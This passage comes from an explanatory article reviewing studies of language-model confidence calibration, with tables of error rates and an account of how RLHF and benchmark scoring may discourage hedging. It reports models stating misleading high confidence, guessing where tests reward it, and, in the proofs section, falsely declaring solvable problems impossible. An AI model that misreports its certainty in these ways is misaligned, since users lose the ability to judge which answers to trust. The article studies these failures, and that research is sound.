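In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, after committing to an analysis plan. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six, which the researchers call chat models, included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two Llama-3.1 models. All 11 had to state their confidence as a number.

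On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. (Weighting the six question sets by size gives about 81% and 72%, so the 9-point gap is more secure than the two levels.) The averages for each set, calculated from the results of the individual models, vary widely:

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 84% | 59% |
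| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 82% | 94% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, except Llama-3.1-8B, which was overconfident on all six.

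The logic puzzles show the effect of difficulty most clearly, because the same questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got about 96% of them right and stated 94% confidence on average, so testing only those four would have shown little overconfidence. The other seven got 37% right and stated 78% confidence. Their accuracy was 59 points lower than the first group's, but their confidence was only 16 points lower. GPT-4o, for example, was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%.

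The order of the table doesn't follow difficulty exactly. The models were more overconfident on trivia, where they were right 82% of the time, than on LifeEval, where they were right 53% of the time. The answer format may partly explain this. On trivia, the models gave one number for their answer, but on the three sets with several options they gave a probability for every option. Tian and colleagues found that asking a model for alternatives tends to lower its confidence. Format can't explain the contrast between the logic puzzles and the two easy sets, though, because all three used the same one.

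### LifeEval

Comparing different question sets always leaves such doubts, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, which varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. A typical question asks the model to guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and to state how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions make the question harder or easier by changing the range to 1, 10 or 20 years, and the prompt always states the range.

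Official US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess of age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex and minimum age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. The researchers can therefore compare the stated confidence on each question with an exact probability instead of a single right or wrong answer.

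When the margin widened from 1 year to 20 years, the models' average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability of success rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Their confidence increased as the task got easier, but by only 46 points, a little more than half of the 82-point increase in the probability of success.

The two groups of models differed greatly:

| On LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
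|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence levels that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

In the fourth row, 0 means that a model's confidence falls as fast as its chance of success, and 1 means that its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3's value was 0.996, so it gave much the same confidence whether the margin was 1 year or 20, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053. The reasoning models adjusted their confidence much more closely to each question's difficulty. Their lower ECE can't come from better answers, since both groups' guesses were almost equally good.

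Some of them may have done so from memory, because the life tables are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the study, check the models' explanations for signs that they had used specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and less than 1% of those from the two Claude Sonnet models. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where there was no sign of memorised values.

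The reasoning models didn't do better on every task. On SciQ, both groups had an average ECE of 0.06 to 0.07. On HaluEval, where the prompt told the models that the ready-made answers were their own, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average confidence of 96%, but only 52% of those answers were right.

Two choices in the study limit what we can conclude from it about the 2023 experiment. It measured confidence expressed in numbers instead of phrases, and the researchers excluded 54 responses that hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no plan for scoring them. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The study is strong evidence that difficulty affects how overconfident models are, but it doesn't measure how often "I'm certain" is wrong.

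### What remains of the 47%

Together, the corrections for faulty measurement lower the share of confident answers that are wrong from 47% to about 35%. They remove the one-sided prompts, then the faulty questions, and then a tenth of the remaining answers as false matches, using the assumptions above. Those assumptions mostly favour the models, but they leave out any unfinished answers that the researchers may have scored as wrong.

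The difficulty of the questions explains why the figure was so high on this test, but a wrong answer to a hard question is still wrong. The error rate among confident answers seems to depend heavily on how many answers a model gets wrong overall. The newer models that Rathi and colleagues tested in English also followed this pattern. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate both overall and among confident answers, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest.

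If the questions had been easier, a much smaller share of the 2023 models' confident answers would probably have been wrong, even if the models had chosen their words no better. The 47% therefore isn't a good estimate of how often a confident chatbot was wrong in 2023, because people also asked many questions that were easier than a university exam.

Hard questions and prompt wording don't as easily explain why the 47% is so close to the overall error rate of about 55%. The experiment's questions came from 57 subjects, so each model must have found some much easier than others and could have saved "I'm certain" for those. Yet answers with that phrase were only about eight points more likely to be right than answers overall, and some of that difference may come from pooling strong and weak models. The models also used the strongest phrases available, although their unreliable sense of difficulty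 called for milder ones. A user who saw "absolutely certain" couldn't tell whether the model found the question hard.

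## How often the confident answers of recent models are wrong

In tests from 2026, the share of very confident answers that were wrong ranged from zero to well over half, depending on the model and the task, so no single figure can replace the 47% from 2023. GPT-5.6 Sol got about 18% of its most confident answers wrong on a set of financial documents, while the later GPT-6.1 Sol got about 2% wrong on questions about satellite images.

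In all of these tests, models had to state their confidence as a number, so the results don't show how often today's models are wrong when they say "I'm certain." Rathi and colleagues applied the 2023 measure to phrases, but they tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which date from 2024.

### Questions about a folder of documents

The most detailed error rates come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez's September 2026 audit of models from six AI labs. Sánchez asked the models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, such as credit memos and investment committee minutes. Most questions require several linked steps. For example, to say whether a fund may add to a position, a model has to find the rules that applied on the date of the meeting, the clause that limits position size, and the fund's current value.

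In the clean condition, the folder contained only the documents that the answer depended on. In the buried condition, it also contained many irrelevant ones. The models searched the folder with software tools, answered each question three times per condition, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. These are the results for answers with a confidence of at least 90:

| Model | Answers at 90+, clean | Wrong | Answers at 90+, buried | Wrong |
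|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 of 123 | 17% | 118 of 123 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 122 of 122 | 15% | 103 of 123 | 20% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 104 of 117 | 14% | 101 of 123 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97 of 123 | 5% | 81 of 122 | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 of 123 | 7% | 85 of 123 | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 of 123 | 5% | 76 of 123 | 7% |

The models fall into two groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2 stated a confidence of at least 90 for 92% of their answers, and 18% of those answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max stated that much confidence for only 74% of their answers, and 7% of those were wrong.

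Accuracy doesn't fully explain this difference. Across both conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max were each right about 81% of the time. But Qwen3.8-Max gave most of its wrong answers a confidence below 90%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all of its wrong answers a confidence above 90%. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%, nearly 16 points above its accuracy, so its stated confidence gave users little help in deciding which answers to check.

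Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition. When it stated a confidence of 90% or more, its average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. In the buried condition, its average confidence on such answers was almost the same (93.5%), but only 89% were right.

Answers given with a confidence of 80% to 89% were wrong much more often than that confidence implies. Across all models and both conditions, there were 149 such answers, and 37% of them were wrong, compared with 13% of the answers given with a confidence of 90% or more.

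The audit also reports a "confident wrong" rate, which differs from the error rates above because it counts every wrong answer a model gave before its search budget ran out, whatever confidence the model stated. In the buried condition, this rate was 26% for Qwen3.8-Max, although only 7% of its answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more were wrong.

Five of the six models also took a quiz in which they had to read values from pictures of charts. Most found it easier than the documents, but their confidence didn't reflect this:

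| Model | Charts: confidence | Charts: accuracy | Documents, clean: confidence | Documents, clean: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | 99.9% | 85.2% |

All five were slightly more confident about the documents, although four of them were right less often. GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated on the charts and badly overconfident on the documents, but it stated about 98% in both. Fable 5's good result on the documents may partly be luck, because its usual level of about 90% happened to be close to its accuracy there. (The two tests differ in more than difficulty, so this is only a rough comparison.)

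The error rates for the documents are probably too high, because the grading program rejected some correct answers. For example, it didn't recognise "$8.4M" as "$8.4 million". When Sánchez tried scoring the answers more carefully, the share of wrong answers in the buried condition that had a confidence of at least 80 fell from 72% to about 50%. More than half of the 120 confident errors must have disappeared for the share to fall that far, which would reduce the error rate among answers at 80 or more from 18% to roughly 8%.

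Sánchez calls the new scoring provisional. It relied on automated judgments, and he found that 4 of 34 answers they had changed from wrong to right were in fact wrong. The true rate is probably between 8% and 18%.

Grading faults can also create differences between models. The answer key for one question required a detail that the question didn't ask for, and three of the six models never supplied it. Even if those were the three with the highest number of confident errors, this question would account for at most 18 of their 119 errors at 90 or more. But the other faults could account for more, so the contrast between the two groups is less certain than it appears in the table.

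### Few errors because of few confident answers

A model can also avoid confident errors by rarely being confident. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about how land had changed over four decades of satellite images, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The last two columns are calculations from the first two:

| Model | Share of answers at 0.9+ | Right | Wrong | Confident errors, share of all answers |
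|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 9.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 36.4% | 80.9% | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 96.4% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 15.1% | 13.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made no confident errors, but fewer than one in 50 of its answers were confident. It was often far too cautious. On questions that the models could answer by calculation, it was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence was 71%. Someone who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more would have rejected many correct ones.

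GPT-6.1 Sol's stated confidence was more useful at face value than Opus 5.5's, because more than half of its answers were at 0.9 or above and very few of those were wrong. But the two models were equally good at giving right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 each. A user with enough checked answers could correct for Opus 5.5's caution by trusting its answers at a lower stated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash would be harder to correct for, because its confidence averaged 0.90 on wrong answers and 0.94 on right ones, and its AUROC was only 0.67.

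The same issue makes the results of a November 2026 authorship study easy to misread. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The 18,677 texts included Reddit comments, short stories and 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The models had no web access or list of candidates, and were prompted to give their best answer even when unsure.

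These are the shares of all answers that named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80%:

| Model | Confident errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.1% |

The error rate among confident answers depends on how many of them there were. If Fable 5.2 was at least 80% confident in 10% of its answers, 3% of those were wrong, but if it was that confident in only 1%, 30% of those were wrong. Its average confidence on the publicly available texts was 17%, so at most about a fifth of its answers there, and possibly far fewer, had a confidence of 80% or more.

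Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were right. A confidence of 25% means that an answer is probably wrong, so the model was underconfident. On the publicly available texts, it was right 27% of the time, 10 percentage points above its average confidence.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified only 5.4% of the conference reviewers, whose reviews made up about four-fifths of the texts. If it did about as well on the other texts, at least about half of the answers it gave with 80% confidence or more were wrong, even assuming that all its right answers were among them. Desai and colleagues report that it had the highest average confidence of the models they tested.

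### More accurate models with less reliable confidence

A May 2026 benchmark of logical proofs shows that models that make fewer errors overall don't always make fewer confident errors, though they tended to in the older results. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on 200 proofs in which each step rewrites an expression using given equations, much as in school algebra. They removed a run of steps, about 12 on average, and the model had to fill the gap or say that nothing could fill it. A program checked the answers, so phrasing didn't affect the grading.

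The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers had first asked for a number between 0 and 1, but the models kept to a few values such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. To measure calibration, they took a rating of 5 to mean a 95% chance of being right, and reported how far each model's accuracy was from that. The last column converts these distances into error rates:

| Model | Wrong, all answers | Distance from 95% at rating 5 | Wrong at rating 5 |
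|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 0.8 points | 4% or 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | 5 points | 0% or 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 12 points | 17% |

The first two models have two possible values because the published distance doesn't show whether accuracy was above or below 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy must have been below 95%, since 12 points above would be more than 100%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made by far the fewest errors overall, but the answers it rated 5, the highest rating, were wrong about as often as its answers in general. GPT-5.2 got more than twice as many proofs wrong, but a 5 from GPT-5.2 was a good reason to trust the proof. GPT-5.2 could therefore be more useful to someone who can check only some of the proofs.

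These were the three best-calibrated models. The confidence of Grok-3, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral's Magistral was off by 70 to 90 points, so most of their confident answers were wrong. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 made a more unusual mistake. They claimed that more than 150 of the gaps were impossible to fill when they weren't, typically with a confidence of 4 out of 5, and often gave the complexity of the problem as the reason.

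ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that accuracy and good calibration don't always go together. Their ConfidenceBench covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first author wrote its 200 multiple-choice questions himself and has kept them private, so the models can't have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations with several steps, and another ask for the exact wording of well-known books. The rest ask for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

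Each model answered all the questions three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. In this selection of the results, the last column is the Brier score that each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from one fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
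| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the last four in the table, did worse than a blind guesser who always states 25% (a score of 0.1875). The comparison with a fixed number is fairer because it accounts for how many questions a model got right. By that comparison, Opus 4.1's confidence contained useful information, although its score was worse than the guesser's. Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite would have done better by repeating a single number.

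The volunteer gained most from varying the confidence, with about half the score from using the fixed number. But only one person took the test, and only once, and the difference between 0.103 and 0.105 is well within the variation between a model's runs, so the result doesn't show that models are now better than people at judging their own answers.

A model can also get much of a good score by recognising the type of question, without judging individual questions. If it got every calculation and physical question right with 100% confidence, and guessed at the rest with 25% confidence, its expected score would be 0.094, better than any score in the test. In ordinary use, questions that a model can't answer are often harder to spot than one about a kiosk in Madrid.

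Roughly 40% of Flash-Lite's confident answers on ConfidenceBench were probably wrong. This is an estimate, because ConfidenceBench reports average scores rather than error rates at high confidence. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's answers had a confidence close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. If a tenth of them were at 25%, and three in ten of those were right, then about 42% of the confident answers must have been wrong for the overall accuracy to be 55%. If the confident answers also had an average confidence of 96%, these assumptions reproduce the published Brier score and ECE almost exactly. Other plausible values give much the same error rate. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four types of question.

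### Predicting success on unsolved problems

All these models stated their confidence in an answer, but a model's confidence that it will be able to solve a problem it hasn't yet tried can be much further off. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conjectures, mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

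On 12 August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with the methods of calculus. They told it to choose conjectures that it had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. The model then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computing tools and several copies of itself in parallel. The researchers checked its solutions with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. For some of the harder results, the Lean proofs assume certain geometric facts without proving them.

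The researchers excluded eight problems because someone, or the model itself, had already solved them, and five because of faulty wording. Of the remaining 87, the model expected to solve 62% and solved 10%:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the chances the model stated were far too high. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem.

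The stated chances were much better as a guide to which problems to try first. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that in about 71% of the possible pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance, counting ties as half. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% would have got 4 of the solutions, a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the other 70 problems.

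This AUROC is uncertain because it depends on only nine successes, some of them closely related. One argument settled two of the problems, and another settled three. The test also didn't cover problems to which the model would have given a probability below 50%.

The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident. Suppose its estimates of the chance of solving each problem are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If it lists only the problems with the highest estimates, the list will include many overestimates and leave out many underestimates. The success rate on the list would then fall below the estimates even if the model had no general tendency to be overconfident. The study can't show how much of the 51-point gap arose this way.

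The model failed to solve six of the nine problems that it had said it had at least an 80% chance of solving. It didn't claim to have solved those six, so they aren't confident wrong answers. A mathematician who relied on the predictions would have wasted time but wouldn't have been led to believe a false theorem.

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

The reliability of Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence varied by test. The model tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, but on the financial documents, 15% to 20% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 90 or more were wrong, about three times the rate for Qwen3.8-Max. On the proofs, its highest rating was much less reliable than GPT-5.2's.

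The studies also use different thresholds for a confident answer, such as 80%, 90% or 5 out of 5. A rating of 5 has no exact meaning, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou themselves chose to treat it as 95%. Some samples are small. Claude Fable 5's 5% error rate on the financial documents in the clean condition comes from five errors in 97 answers, so on ordinary statistical assumptions the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 97 answers include repeated answers to the same questions.

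Models also tend to be more overconfident on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard university-level questions with images, and they answered between 27% and 64% correctly. All eight were overconfident on average, by amounts ranging from 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to almost 60 for the worst model. The Claude models were overconfident here even though they were too cautious about satellite images and authorship. A company's models can have a typical style of stating confidence and still be overconfident on some tasks.

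A model's release date says little about its confidence unless one compares similar models from the same company. On ConfidenceBench, newer versions of the same Claude model did better every time:

| Line | Brier scores, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | 0.191, 0.149, 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 0.251, 0.183, 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 0.213, 0.103 |

These improvements are large, though they partly reflect better answers. The difference between two Gemini models with the same version number is even larger, with 3.1 Pro scoring 0.103 and 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that bigger models within a generation are better calibrated, which was true of the Claude and Gemini models. The pattern is less clear for GPT-5, whose small Mini and Nano versions scored 0.131 and 0.133, slightly better than the full model when it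 used little reasoning (0.141). The full model's score improved to 0.117 at the standard reasoning setting but did not improve further at the highest setting.

Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models can also be better calibrated than chat models, though not on every task. A model's type, size and maker can therefore matter more than a few months' difference in age. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.227, while the newer but smaller 3.1 Flash-Lite had a score of 0.367, so someone who switched to the newer model would have had less reason to believe a confident answer.

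## Why models leave out doubt

To build a chatbot, companies start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it on examples of good replies to users, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after that. People choose the better of two replies, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people tend to reject replies that contain "I'm not sure", the chatbot will learn to leave the phrase out, even though nobody intended to make it sound certain.

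Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in models at different stages of training, in a reward model, and in the human preferences used to train that reward model. Their results suggest that training discourages models from expressing doubt, but give much weaker evidence that it encourages them to express certainty.

### Before and after RLHF

The researchers gave their prompts to three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF used more strengtheners. The LLaMA-2 base models also used more weakeners. The LLaMA-2 chat models used more strengtheners overall, though the smallest one still used more weakeners.

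If OpenAI changed nothing else between the second and third versions of GPT-3, the reversal came from RLHF. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because the chat models had gone through both. Both comparisons also only count markers, so a base model that hedged at random would look as good as one that hedged the answers it was likely to get wrong.

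RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer replies, so the models might have sounded certain because they always picked the most probable wording. But when researchers raised the temperature to its maximum, which makes less probable wording more likely to be picked, expressions of certainty still outnumbered expressions of doubt.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar change in numerical confidence. Two open models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, both before and after training on human preferences. Before this training they gave a range of scores, and afterwards they mostly gave scores near the top.

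### What the reward model and the human choices favour

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common wordings from their main experiment and averaged the scores:

| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Weakener | −1.86 |

In the usual design, a reward model gives a reply a $1/(1+e^{-d})$ chance of beating one that scores $d$ points lower. If that holds here, the model would give an average plain statement about a 96% chance of beating an average strengthener, and the strengthener about a 94% chance of beating a weakener.

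The paper calls this a bias towards certainty, but adding "I'm certain" to a plain statement lowered its score by 3.2 points, which is more than the 2.7-point gap between expressions of certainty and doubt. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn above all to answer without a marker, as the 2023 models did in about 19 of 20 answers to the basic prompt. The scores explain the surplus of strengtheners less well. Training on them would not encourage a model to add "absolutely certain" unprompted, though when a prompt requires a marker, a strengthener lowers the score less than a weakener does.

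The human choices show a much weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets used to train the reward model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| With a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both weakeners (expressions of doubt) and strengtheners (expressions of certainty) were more common in the rejected texts. Since each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a weakener was chosen about 47% of the time and one with a strengthener about 48%. This small difference is weak evidence of a bias against doubt in particular. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence, because people preferred weakeners 8% less often than strengtheners. They also preferred texts with neither to texts with either one.

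*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. The direct comparisons support this, but they don't show that annotators prefer "I'm certain" to a plain statement.

Such small differences in the data seem unlikely to produce such large differences in the scores, which the test of the reward model may have exaggerated. The paper describes the replies as markers such as "I think it's", so it is unclear whether they went on to name a city. If not, they were unfinished sentences and deserved low scores whatever their tone. The paper also tested only one reward model.

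Writers hedge more when they know less, so the people choosing between texts may have rejected some of the hedged ones for being wrong or vague rather than for the hedging itself.

Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the reply the same. They took good and bad replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when the reply was bad. The researchers didn't compare either version with the same reply without a score, so the result is evidence that reward models favor high stated confidence over low, but it doesn't show whether they favor it over none.

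### Right-or-wrong scoring

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of models' hallucination to tests. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a base model will inevitably make some errors, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. It predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better policy. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining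 scores 0.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a model with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

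$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper says 2, apparently by mistake.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has −0.2, so the model should abstain.

The argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they guess without expressing doubt. "I'm not sure, maybe it's (A)" earns the same point as "(A)" if the grader checks only the letter, so such a test neither rewards nor penalizes hedging. The bias against weakeners in RLHF could discourage hedging, which would make the two explanations complementary. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats scoring and human feedback as complementary causes of false answers.

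Kalai and colleagues don't test whether changing the benchmarks would change the models. Benchmarks affect models indirectly, through developers who want high scores. The incentive is more direct when developers use the same scoring as a reward in training, which is a standard way to teach models to reason. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. But this training doesn't always make stated confidence unreliable, since Michael and colleagues found reasoning models much better calibrated than chat models on one of their tasks.

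### Confidence in the model's own answers

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, published a comparison of newer models before and after training for chat. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They also ran the trained versions without the chat format, the layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. These are averages over the six models:

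| Version | Accuracy | ECE, option probabilities | ECE, confidence in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Trained for chat, without chat format | 72% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Trained for chat, with chat format | 73% | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat format made calibration slightly worse still. The study can't show how much of this came from RLHF because it treats everything between the base model and the finished one as a single step.

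The figures for confidence stated in words come from a scale that ran from "very low" to "very high". The models rated each of the four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong by design. This inflates the ECE of any model that gives high ratings to everything. It also means the figures don't show how often a model's chosen answer is wrong when it expresses high confidence.

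The researchers then placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn:

| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +16 points | +8 points |
| Stated percentage | +18 points | +11 points |
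| Words, converted to numbers | +27 points | +22 points |

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options were in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn.

The researchers inserted all four answers in this test, so the models hadn't chosen them. The prompts also differed slightly, since one asked for a percentage for "your answer" and the other for "the answer". But on grade-school maths problems with open answers, the models were also 10 to 20 points more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn rather than the user's. If models mainly tended to please the user, we would expect them to be more confident in answers in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having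 given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this reduced the expected calibration error of confidence stated in words by 26 points on average. Most of the answers were wrong, so any method that lowered confidence would have produced some of that gain. The researchers saw no clear difference in how the models' confidence behaved for right and wrong answers, so the method may do little to identify errors. It also helps only someone who asks for a confidence level, not a user who receives a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.

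### Correcting the reward

If biased rewards cause overconfidence, correcting them should reduce it. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping some of the labels in the preference data, but they didn't try it, and they warn that it could introduce new biases. Leng and colleagues tested two other corrections, using numerical confidence.

In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on replies with random confidence scores, so that it would prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a reply, gets the reward $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares that with a running average $\bar{r}$ of past rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

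$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

A reply one point above the average gains 0.8 points if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a reply one point below the average, the gain and loss are reversed. Neither method needs an answer key, but both depend on how the reward model scores replies.

The researchers tested the methods on two small models and six sets of questions. These are the averages for Llama3-8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

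| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% |
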